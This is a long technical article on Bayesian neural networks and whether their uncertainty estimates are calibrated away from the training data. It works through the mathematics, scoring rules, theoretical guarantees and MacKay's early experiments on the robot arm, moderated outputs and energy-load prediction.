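# Bayesian neural networks and the evidence for calibrated uncertainty outside the training data, from MacKay's 1992 experiments to current benchmarks

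## What a Bayesian neural network claims about its own uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, and each setting counts in proportion to how plausible it was before training and how well it fits the training data. The more the settings disagree about an input, the less certain the prediction is. The training data force the settings to agree only where there are data, so predictions should become less certain elsewhere. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the idea in the first half of the 1990s, and researchers have been testing whether predictions do become less certain away from the training data ever since.

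Researchers care about a network's uncertainty because an ordinary network returns an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Kendall and Gal (2017) open *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of an assisted-driving car confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argue that the system might have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to that reading.

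### From one weight setting to a distribution

A network is a function $y(x; w)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer below and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function; the vector $w$ collects all the weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly compares the outputs with the known targets, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The finished network uses the weights reached when training stops. Other weights may fit the same data just as well and give quite different outputs at a new input, but the finished network contains no record of them.

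Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, writes out the alternative for regression, the prediction of a number. It begins with a prior, a distribution over the weights that holds before any data arrive. Bishop's is a Gaussian centred on zero:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the prior on smaller weights. The likelihood then gives the probability of the observed targets $t_1,\dots,t_N$ under a particular $w$. If each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$, it is

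$$p(D\mid w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\{y(x_n;w)-t_n\}^2\right)$$

where $D$ stands for the training data. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The predictive distribution for the target $t$ at a new input $x$ is an average over that posterior:

$$p(t\mid x,D)=\int p(t\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

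Classification uses the same integral and changes only the likelihood, as Neal (2022) explains in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*. The network has one output per class, and the softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities that sum to one.

All this is closer to ordinary practice than it looks. The negative logarithm of Bishop's posterior is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_n\{y(x_n;w)-t_n\}^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

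which is the usual squared error plus the usual penalty on large weights ("weight decay"). Anyone who trains a network to the minimum of this expression has found the peak of a Bayesian posterior, and then predicts as though the whole posterior sat at that one point. If the posterior is narrow, little goes wrong.

Nobody can carry out the predictive integral exactly for an ordinary network of useful size. It runs over every weight at once, the output depends on the weights nonlinearly, and the normalising constant $p(D)$ is another integral of the same kind. Brute force is hopeless: a grid with ten values per weight needs $10^{100}$ evaluations for a network of a hundred weights, and one image classifier that Neal trained for his 2022 talk had 239,370 parameters. So practitioners average over a finite number of draws $w_1,\dots,w_T$,

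$$p(t\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p(t\mid x,w_i)$$

and the difficulty moves to getting draws from the posterior, or from something near it. MacKay replaced the posterior by a Gaussian around its peak. Variational inference fits some other simple distribution by optimisation. Markov chain Monte Carlo generates a long random sequence of weight settings whose frequencies approach the posterior. Neal, who has worked on this last method since the 1990s, doubts that either of the others captures the true posterior well, but his own is exact only in the limit of long runs. A published error bar from a Bayesian network therefore nearly always mixes the consequences of the model with the errors of an approximation, and it can be hard to tell which of them an experiment has tested.

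### Noise and ignorance

A forecast can be wide because the target is noisy, as when a sensor has a fixed measurement error. This aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the weights were known exactly. A forecast can also be wide because the data are consistent with several weight settings that give different predictions. More data could remove this epistemic uncertainty.

For regression the law of total variance separates the two. Let $\sigma^2(x;w)$ be the noise variance at input $x$ under weights $w$, and let the subscript $w$ mark an average or variance over the posterior:

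$$\operatorname{Var}(t\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w[y(x;w)]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma^2(x;w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Kendall and Gal estimate the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the variance from draws of the network's weights. Each draw yields a predicted value and a noise variance. The variance of the predicted values is the epistemic part, the average of the noise variances is the aleatoric part, and the error bar is the square root of their sum. If three draws predict 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, each with a noise variance of 0.25, the epistemic part is 0.17, the total is 0.42 and the error bar is 0.65. If all three draws had predicted 2.5, only the noise would remain and the error bar would be 0.5.

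Bishop shows the effect on a toy problem with 30 points from a sine curve and a network of four hidden units. The noise term is the same for all inputs, so any change in the error bars comes from uncertainty in the weights. The error bars widen where there are few points.

Classification needs a different yardstick, since class labels have no variance in the ordinary sense. The usual choice is the entropy $H[p]=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is zero for a certain forecast and largest when all classes are equally probable. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use it to make the split

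$$\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x,D)]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\,H[p(y\mid x,w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the weights, on average, from seeing the label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues had already used it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) to choose which example to label next, and they interpreted it as disagreement between settings of the weights. It is high where the averaged forecast is uncertain but each setting is confident.

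Suppose a network has two classes and two equally plausible weight settings. If one setting gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.693 (using natural logarithms). Each setting's own forecast has an entropy of 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 is epistemic. If both settings give 0.5, the averaged forecast is the same but none of the entropy is epistemic, so a user who sees only the averaged probabilities cannot tell the two cases apart.

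Depeweg and colleagues trained a small network on 750 inputs from three clusters, with noise that varied along the axis. The epistemic part of the uncertainty rose between the clusters, where inputs were sparse, but the total uncertainty did not reveal those gaps. In a simulated control problem, the epistemic part peaked in one corner of the space although the data were scarcest in another, because the system's behaviour near the first corner was harder to learn. Epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on more than distance from the data. It also depended on the method of approximation. One setting of their fitting procedure split the uncertainty much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (an accurate sampling method) did, but other settings, including variational inference, did not.

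The definition is also ambiguous, because "more data could remove it" doesn't specify where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All training data lie at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1 the label equals a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information at input 1 stays at $\log 2$, its maximum, however many examples arrive at input 0, but a single label from input 1 reduces it to zero. Young concludes that the common definition and the common measure contradict each other. A defender of the definition can answer that "more data" always meant data from anywhere, and Young replies that in practice it usually means more data of the same kind. The example is contrived, but it is close to the ordinary situation of a network outside its training region, the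 part of the input space where training data lie.

The mutual-information split remains standard, and a survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), lists detecting unfamiliar inputs among the split's uses. But the split has other critics. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes proofs that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses the variance of each class probability across weight settings instead.

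### Three claims that come apart

People who call a network's uncertainty "good" may mean any of three things. The first is that uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training region. The second is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70 percent of the events forecast at 70 percent happen. Calibration always refers to a particular distribution of inputs. The third is out-of-distribution detection, which means that some score computed from the forecast separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Kendall and Gal make a claim of this third kind when they write that epistemic uncertainty can identify examples from outside the data and aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot.

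A small example shows how weakly these are related. Suppose a model predicts a number at two inputs, one inside the training region and one far outside it. Its errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 inside the region and 4 outside.

Model A's error bar grows from 1 at the inside input to 1.5 at the outside input, so a threshold of 1.2 separates the two perfectly. But its 95 percent intervals (the prediction plus or minus 1.96 error bars) contain the truth only 54 percent of the time at the outside input. Model B's error bar is 3.36 at both inputs. Its 95 percent intervals contain the truth almost always at the inside input and 90 percent of the time at the outside input, which averages to 95 percent on an equal mix of the two. Model B is therefore calibrated at that level and on that mix, but its error bar doesn't grow outside and can't be used to tell the two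 inputs apart.

Error bars that grow away from the training data do not guarantee detection of unfamiliar inputs either. If the training region includes some inputs with very noisy targets, model A rightly reports an error bar of 3 there. A detector that uses the total error bar would then rank those training inputs as more unfamiliar than the new input, whose error bar is 1.5. Using only the epistemic part as the detection score avoids this, but only to the extent that the model separates that part accurately from the noise.

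### How to score a forecast

No single outcome refutes a probability, so calibration takes many forecasts to check. The usual summary for classifiers is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence (the probability of the predicted class) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

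If a model makes only 100 predictions, all at 90 percent confidence, and 75 are correct, its expected calibration error is 0.15, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Adding 300 predictions at 60 percent confidence, of which 180 are correct, lowers the error to 0.0375 because the new predictions have no gap, but the original 100 are as overconfident as before. A reliability diagram, which *VOLTA* (2026) describes as a plot of accuracy against confidence, would still show this overconfidence.

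Measuring accuracy is no substitute for checking calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that miscalibration can worsen while classification error falls. Conversely, a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day has no calibration error, even though the forecasts don't distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

Two other scores penalise that forecaster. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of forecast probabilities and the vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, the 100 predictions above have a negative log-likelihood of 0.655 and a Brier score of 0.42. If the same predictions were made at 75 percent confidence, the scores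 would improve to 0.562 and 0.375. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A prediction that gives the true class a probability of 0.001 has a negative log-likelihood of 6.9, while its Brier score cannot exceed 2. Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a better score does not by itself show better uncertainty estimates.

For regression, the negative log-likelihood uses the predictive density instead of a probability, and calibration is assessed by comparing the nominal level of each predictive interval with its coverage, the share of held-out targets that fall inside it. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), for example, computes the root mean squared difference between the two over a set of intervals.

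Detection is measured separately, by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. In the example with two inputs, model A reaches 1.0 and model B 0.5, which is chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every error bar by a hundred leaves it unchanged but ruins calibration. AUROC also depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. The growth of uncertainty away from the data has no standard score, and authors tend to show it in a plot with one input dimension, as Bishop did.

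A good calibration score on one distribution of inputs does not guarantee a good score on another. For this reason, Ovadia et al. (2019) tested classifiers on shifted inputs in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They found that recalibrating a network after training, the traditional remedy, fell short on those inputs.

### What Bayesian theory guarantees

Bayesian theory guarantees exact calibration if the true weights are drawn from the prior and the data are generated from the likelihood with those weights. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistical software Stan, proves this in a few lines. Under these conditions, the weights and data together are a draw from their joint distribution. By the definition of conditional probability, the true weights given the data then follow exactly the posterior distribution. Over many repetitions of this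 process, a 90 percent posterior interval therefore contains the true value 90 percent of the time.

The same reasoning applies to predictions. Given the data, a new target generated from those weights follows the predictive distribution exactly. The argument does not require the new input to lie near the training data, so in principle the guarantee holds at any distance.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) stresses that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single parameter value. At a distant input where the data have no influence and the prior gives the function's value a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent interval is roughly $\pm 1.96$. This interval always contains a true value of 0.5 and never contains a true value of 3. The guarantee holds if the true value is drawn from this prior, because values outside the interval, such as 3, then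 occur only about 5 percent of the time.

Stan's page cites Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) in support of this kind of calibration, but his theorem concerns a different situation. Each day, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day and then learns whether it rained. Dawid proves that the average forecast and the frequency of rain converge, with probability one, over any endless series of days selected using only what the forecaster knew at the time of each forecast. That probability is the forecaster's own, so the result is only that a coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, is certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

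Dawid thought this was embarrassing for the theory. If 80 percent of temperatures had exceeded the forecaster's medians for years, any sensible person would start to correct for it, but a coherent forecaster of Dawid's kind is not allowed to. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, accepted the theorem but found the conclusion less alarming because coherence is such a weak requirement. For example, someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

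Dawid requires further conditions for forecasts to be calibrated in fact, and not just in the forecaster's opinion. The model must contain the true distribution of the data, the prior must not exclude any part of the model, and the parameters must be learnable from enough data. No prior can guarantee calibration without such conditions. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves this by constructing, for any given prior, a data source for which its forecasts are miscalibrated. The source responds to each forecast by making the event happen with a different frequency, so that it might rain on 80 percent of the days given a 30 percent forecast.

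Dawid's result also assumes that the forecaster learns the outcome of every forecast. This condition fails outside the training region, because a network receives no outcomes once training has ended. Its forecasts at unfamiliar inputs depend on the prior and on what the prior implies about how those inputs relate to the training data.

A change to Young's two-input example shows what happens when that prior is wrong. If the model starts with a 90 percent belief that the hidden bit is 1, but the bit is 1 only half the time, its forecast at input 1 will be 90 percent and will come true in only half of many such problems. Data can correct a poor prior within the training region, but even a billion more examples at input 0 would not change this forecast, because they contain no information about the hidden bit.

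This doubt applies to neural network priors. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) observes that researchers commonly choose Gaussian priors because they make approximate inference tractable, not because anyone holds the corresponding beliefs. Beliefs about individual weights are hard to hold anyway. The weight prior matters because it implies a prior over functions, which Neal showed becomes a Gaussian process for very wide networks (a distribution over functions in which any finite set of values is jointly Gaussian). A user who chooses a variance for the weights is also choosing how the function behaves far from the data, usually without checking that behavior.

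A wrong likelihood makes predictions miscalibrated even where data are plentiful. Suppose the model assumes constant noise, but the true standard deviation is 1 at half the inputs and 3 at the other half. With endless data, the fitted standard deviation settles at about 2.24. The 95 percent intervals then contain nearly every target at the quiet inputs and about 86 percent at the noisy ones, and no choice of weights can fix this. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) argues more generally that when a model is misspecified, even its best parameter value is not calibrated, and that strengthening or weakening the likelihood is not enough to fix the problem. Its proofs rely on assumptions that neural networks do not meet, so the claim about strengthening or weakening the likelihood is only suggestive for them.

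The prior's influence does not always fade as data accumulate. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) demonstrates this in a setting where the inner weights can take only a finite list of candidate values, which makes the predictive distribution an exactly computable mixture of Gaussians, one for each candidate. Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 candidates that fit the training data equally well, so only the prior determined their relative probabilities. The candidates gave different predictions at new inputs, and the predictive variance increased when the network, the input dimension and the training set were enlarged in proportion. Fisher and Marzouk suggest that the exact predictive distribution of such networks may be poorly calibrated, though they measured its spread and not its coverage, and they designed the prior specifically for this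 experiment.

Simulation cannot establish whether a network's uncertainty is calibrated on real data. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a test that draws parameters from the prior, generates data from them and checks whether an algorithm's posterior behaves as the guarantee requires. Passing shows that the computation is right for the assumed model, but not that the model fits the real world. Dawid recommended treating one's own probabilities like the output of a diagnostic system, using them only as long as they seem to work and being open to revising them once they clearly conflict with what happens. Outside a network's training data, that conflict can be seen only after someone collects labels there.

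## MacKay's experiments, 1991 to 1994

David MacKay developed his version of the Bayesian neural network as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, where he defended his thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (1992), in December 1991. He tested the network on artificial problems whose true rule he knew, so he could have produced correct labels for any input, including inputs far outside the training data, where most users of a network have no labels.

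### A Gaussian around the most probable weights

MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, starts from the usual training objective, squared error plus weight decay, which he writes as

$$M(w)=\beta E_D(w)+\alpha E_W(w)$$

where $E_D$ is half the sum of squared errors and $E_W$ is half the sum of squared weights. At the minimum of $M$, the most probable weights $w_{MP}$, he computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective with respect to the weights:

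$$A=\beta\,\nabla\nabla E_D+\alpha I$$

The larger the second derivative in a given direction, the more a small change in the weights worsens the fit, and the narrower the posterior is in that direction. MacKay approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with mean $w_{MP}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$, a method now known as the Laplace approximation.

A second approximation converts uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about outputs. Near $w_{MP}$ the output is roughly linear in the weights, with a slope $g(x)$, the gradient of the output at input $x$ with respect to each weight. The variance of the predicted target is then

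$$\sigma^2(x)=g(x)^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}g(x)+\frac{1}{\beta}$$

The first term is the epistemic uncertainty, which changes with $x$. The second is the noise, which MacKay assumed to be the same for every $x$. He credits earlier work by John Denker and Yann LeCun, who had published error bars based on the Hessian in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (1991).

A model with two weights is enough to see why this error bar grows away from the data. Let the output be $w_0+w_1x$, and suppose that someone has taken 100 measurements with noise variance 1, all of them at $x=1$. These measurements fix the sum $w_0+w_1$ very well and leave the difference $w_0-w_1$ free, apart from the prior. With $\alpha=1$, the Hessian is

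$$A=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix}$$

and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.10 at $x=1$ but 1.41 at $x=-1$. The numbers outside the diagonal are what make the difference. If the user saves effort by keeping only the diagonal of $A$ before inverting it, the model treats the two weights as independently known to high precision, and the growth nearly vanishes:

| Input $x$ | 1 (all the data) | 0 | −1 | 2 |
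|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bar without noise, full Hessian | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Error bar without noise, diagonal only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

With only the diagonal, the model's uncertainty is lower at $x=0$, where there is no data, than at $x=1$, where there are a hundred measurements.

### Choosing the weight decay by the evidence

The formula for the error bar contains $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so someone has to choose them. MacKay adapted a method that he attributes to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. It picks the values that maximise the evidence, the probability of the training data after integrating over all weights. For $k$ weights and $N$ targets, the Gaussian approximation gives

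$$\log p(D\mid\alpha,\beta)=-\beta E_D-\alpha E_W-\tfrac12\log\det A+\tfrac k2\log\alpha+\tfrac N2\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi}$$

with $E_D$ and $E_W$ evaluated at $w_{MP}$. The terms in $\det A$ and $\alpha$ compare the width of the posterior with the width of the prior. If the data narrow a weight to a hundredth of its prior range, that weight multiplies the evidence by roughly 0.01, and a model gains by including it only if the fit makes the data more than a hundred times as probable. MacKay calls this multiplier the Occam factor, because it counts against models with more freedom than the data call for.

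Setting the derivatives to zero yields two equations that a program can use to update $\alpha$ and $\beta$ during training:

$$2\alpha E_W=\gamma,\qquad 2\beta E_D=N-\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\beta\nabla\nabla E_D$, which measure how sharply the data constrain each direction in weight space. A direction with $\lambda_i=99\alpha$ adds 0.99 to $\gamma$, and one with $\lambda_i=\alpha/9$ adds only 0.1. So $\gamma$ is the number of parameters that the data, rather than the prior, determine. The user needs no validation set, so all the data can go into the fit.

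MacKay compared the evidence with test error for a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not generalise best, while those with high evidence tended to have low test error. The correlation was much poorer when a single weight-decay constant governed all the weights. A single constant makes the penalty depend on the choice of units. If someone records the targets in centimetres instead of metres, the weights into the output must grow a hundredfold, but the weights into the hidden units need not change. Using a separate constant for each group of weights removes this dependence. The poor correlation was a sign of a bad prior, and MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, counts this kind of diagnosis among the benefits of the method. But the diagnosis relies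 on test errors, so it can only reveal faults that matter where there are test data.

The two-weight model shows how much this matters for extrapolation. At $x=-1$ the epistemic variance is $2/\alpha$, and the hundred measurements at $x=1$ influence it only through the choice of $\alpha$. If the targets at $x=1$ average about 1.4, the equation for $\alpha$ gives $\alpha=1$ and the error bar at $x=-1$ is 1.4. If they average 14, it gives $\alpha\approx0.01$ and the error bar is 14. The method estimates how large the function may be away from the data from its size at the data. That's a reasonable guess if the function behaves similarly everywhere, but there is no reason to trust it otherwise.

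Treating $\alpha$ as known also ignores the uncertainty about its value. MacKay's procedure integrates over the weights and then fixes $\alpha$ at its best value. In *Hyperparameters*, he compares this with integrating over $\alpha$ first and then finding the most probable weights. In *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, Hans Henrik Thodberg considers the remaining uncertainty about $\alpha$ negligible if a network has many weights and few weight-decay constants. This is plausible near the data. In the two-weight example, however, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and $\log\alpha$ is uncertain by about $\sqrt{2/\gamma}=1.4$, which is a factor of four in $\alpha$ and of two in the error bar at $x=-1$.

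### The robot arm

MacKay's main regression experiment used an arm with two joints. The inputs are the two joint angles and the targets are the two coordinates of the hand:

$$y_1=r_1\cos x_1+r_2\cos(x_1+x_2),\qquad y_2=r_1\sin x_1+r_2\sin(x_1+x_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the lengths of the two parts of the arm. MacKay generated 200 input-output pairs from two separate regions of the input space and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. He trained a network of 19 hidden units on them and plotted its error bars across the inputs.

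The error bars became much larger around the perimeter of the data and slightly larger in the gap between the two regions. MacKay remarks that he would not have obtained this with a diagonal Hessian. As the two-weight example illustrates, the diagonal discards the information about which combinations of weights the data leave free. Decades later, researchers proved related results about approximations that treat all weights as independent.

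A straight line fitted to two clusters partly explains why the gap is so much less uncertain than the perimeter. With ten measurements at $x=-1$, ten at $x=1$, noise variance 1 and a negligible $\alpha$, the epistemic variance is $(1+x^2)/20$. The error bar is 0.32 at the clusters and 0.71 at $x=3$, but only 0.22 at the centre of the gap, because fixing the line's height at both clusters also fixes it between them. A network can bend between clusters, so it is more uncertain there than a line, and how much more depends on how sharply the prior allows the function to bend. Since the robot arm's rule is smooth, a small increase in uncertainty in the gap may well have been appropriate, but a plot of error bars isn't enough to tell whether it was.

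MacKay believed that the Gaussian approximation broke down for networks with more than about 19 hidden units, so the network in the plot is about the largest for which he could trust it. That network has 97 weights and biases, with about two training pairs, or four target values, for each. Thodberg cites MacKay for a rule of thumb that the approximation is good with at least three training examples per weight. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples. Radford Neal soon applied Monte Carlo sampling, which does not assume a Gaussian posterior, to the same robot arm problem.

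The plot is good evidence that the method can produce error bars of the right general shape, but it extends only a short distance outside the data. MacKay reported no coverage test there, which is a little surprising because he could have computed as many true hand positions as he wanted from the formula for the arm. The experiment therefore supports the claim that uncertainty grows away from the data, for one smooth problem and one small network, but it doesn't test whether the error bars are calibrated there.

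Far beyond the plotted range, the error bars stop growing and settle at a constant. This is because MacKay's hidden units use the tanh function, which levels off at $-1$ and $1$. Far from the data, nearly every unit's output is near one of these limits, where a small change in the unit's incoming weights makes no difference, so the corresponding entries of $g(x)$ fall to zero.

If a network has a single hidden unit, $y=v\tanh(ux)$, and both weights have a most probable value of 1 and independent posterior standard deviations of 0.2, the formula gives an error bar of 0.17 at $x=1$ and 0.20 at both $x=5$ and $x=50$. This is about right, because $u$ is almost certainly positive. But if the standard deviation of $u$ were 1, there would be a 16 percent chance that $u$ is negative and that the output at $x=50$ is near $-1$ instead of 1. The true standard deviation of the output would be about 0.75,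 but the formula would still give 0.20 because it only accounts for small changes around the most probable weights. The approximation can therefore underestimate the standard deviation by a factor of almost four at distant inputs, even when the posterior is Gaussian.

### Moderated outputs

For a classifier, MacKay had to work out how uncertainty about the weights should change the predicted probability. A network for two classes computes an activation $a$ and turns it into a probability with the logistic function $f(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. Under the Gaussian approximation, the activation at a new input has mean $a$, its value at the most probable weights, and variance $s^2=g^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}g$, where $g$ is now the gradient of the activation. The Bayesian forecast is the average of the logistic function over this Gaussian. This average has no exact closed form, but it can be approximated well.

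The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ has nearly the same shape as the logistic function. The slope of $f(a)$ at zero is $1/4$ and the slope of $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the two match if $\lambda^2=\pi/8$. Unlike the logistic function, $\Phi$ has an exact average over a Gaussian:

$$\int\Phi(\lambda a')\,\mathcal N(a';a,s^2)\,da'=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda a}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2s^2}}\right)$$

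Changing back to the logistic function gives what MacKay called the moderated output:

$$p(\text{class }1\mid x,D)\approx f(\kappa a),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

If $a=4$ and $s^2=16$, the most probable weights alone give a probability of 0.98. With $\kappa=0.37$, the activation shrinks to 1.48 and the probability falls to about 0.81. If $s^2$ were only 0.1, the probability would hardly change. Since $\kappa$ is always positive, moderation never moves a probability across one half, so it cannot change which class is more probable. Any benefit can appear only in a score that uses the probabilities, such as the negative log-likelihood.

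MacKay tested moderation on points drawn from six Gaussian clusters. He trained about 100 networks on 300 points and tested them on 5,000. Moderation improved performance overall but made some of the best networks slightly worse. The thesis lists the overall improvement among its main results.

The example above shows how that can happen. Moderation raises the negative log-likelihood of a correct forecast from 0.02 to 0.20 and lowers that of a wrong one from 4.02 to 1.69, so it lowers the average only if more than about 7 percent of such forecasts are wrong. A network that has found nearly the right boundary between the classes may be wrong less often than that, in which case its original confidence was justified. Moderation helps overconfident networks most. MacKay's result fits this pattern, though the slight losses might also mean that the Gaussian approximation overestimated $s^2$ for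 some networks.

Unlike the robot-arm plot, this experiment compared forecasts with outcomes. But the test points came from the same clusters as the training points, so the improvement was shown only within the training region, including its sparse parts, where 300 points leave some doubt about the boundary. The experiment did not test inputs from a seventh cluster. The better log-likelihood also does not establish calibration, because lowering a network's confidence from 98 percent to 81 percent improves its score even if it is right only 60 percent of the time.

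### Choosing where to measure next

If error bars really mark the places where a model lacks data, they should also help to decide where to collect more. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, worked this out for models with a Gaussian posterior. A new measurement at $x$ adds $\beta g(x)g(x)^{\mathsf T}$ to the Hessian, and the posterior becomes narrower by an amount that does not depend on the measured value. The expected gain in information about the weights is the drop in the entropy of the posterior:

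$$\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\!\left(A+\beta gg^{\mathsf T}\right)}{\det A}=\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\beta\,g^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}g\right)$$

This is the mutual information between the new target and the weights, the quantity that Houlsby and colleagues later used for classifiers. It is largest where the epistemic variance is largest relative to the noise, so the best place to measure is where the error bar is widest.

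Applied literally, the rule favors measurements at the unsampled extremes of the input space. In the two-weight model, with its hundred measurements at $x=1$, another measurement there yields 0.005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), one at $x=-1$ yields 0.55 and one at $x=-10$ yields 2.06. A measurement at $-10$ may be useless to someone who wants to know the function between 0 and 2.

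MacKay therefore distinguishes several things that one might want information about. Apart from the weights as a whole, the user may care about the output in some region of interest, or about which of two rival models is right. For the output at a single point $u$, the expected gain is

$$-\tfrac12\log\!\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, under the current posterior, between the output at $u$ and the proposed measurement. A distant measurement is then worth taking only if it is informative about the place that matters. To tell two models apart, the user should measure where their predictions differ by more than their error bars can explain.

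Each of these criteria takes for granted that the model can represent the true function, and MacKay warned in his abstract that this could turn out to be where they are most vulnerable. In the two-weight model, suppose that the user wants to know the output at $x=0$, where the epistemic error bar is 0.71. Measuring at $x=0$ reduces it to 0.58, but measuring at $x=-10$ reduces it to 0.13, so even the more careful criterion prefers the distant point. The calculation is right if the function is a straight line, because a distant measurement determines the slope more precisely. If the function curves between $-10$ and 1, the prediction at $x=0$ will be wrong, but its error bar will still be small.

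### Energy loads and minced pork

*Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes MacKay's winning entry in a competition that the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. In the first part, entrants received hourly records of the weather and of a building's energy use from September to December 1989, with 2,926 measurements for each of three targets: electricity, cooling water and heating water. They had to predict these targets for the next 54 days from the weather alone. The organisers scored only the predictions and did not ask for error bars.

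MacKay's networks had 4 to 8 hidden units and many inputs, including averages of the weather over several time spans. He gave each input its own weight-decay constant, and the evidence framework raised this constant for inputs that did not help. He and Neal called this automatic relevance determination. A typical model had 28 such control constants and took about a day to optimise on a workstation. Numerical problems made the evidence unreliable for comparing whole networks, so MacKay ranked them by their error on held-out data and averaged the predictions of the best ones.

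MacKay's errors were much larger on the test period than on the training data. The root mean square residual rose from 28.0 to 64.7 for electricity, from 0.331 to 0.642 for cooling water and from 0.279 to 0.533 for heating water. He still beat the other entrants comfortably on heating water, where his networks correctly predicted that the relation between temperature and consumption would shift in the test period. Most other entries for heating water were biased by more than a quarter of the average value.

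The electricity predictions were too high by 50 units on average. MacKay later learned the likely reasons. The building was a university engineering centre in Texas, where the students had not returned until a couple of weeks into January and the computer science department had moved out, a move that was not recorded in any of the inputs.

MacKay's account does not give the Bayesian error bars, so we cannot tell from it whether they were wide enough to warn of the errors on electricity. If the noise stayed at the level of the training residuals, the epistemic part of the error bar would have had to reach about 58, twice the noise, to account for those errors. With noise alone, and assuming roughly Gaussian residuals, the 95 percent intervals would have contained little more than half of the targets. There is reason to expect that the error bars would have been too narrow, because MacKay's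 noise model treated the hourly residuals as independent. He saw that they drifted together for long stretches and called for a model that allowed for this. If ten consecutive residuals carry only as much information as one independent residual, the data term in the Hessian is ten times too large, and the epistemic error bar in well-determined directions is about three times too small.

The relation between inputs and outputs had also changed, which is a different problem from covariate shift. A posterior over weights represents uncertainty about one fixed relation. More data from the autumn of 1989 would have reduced that uncertainty, even though the relation no longer held.

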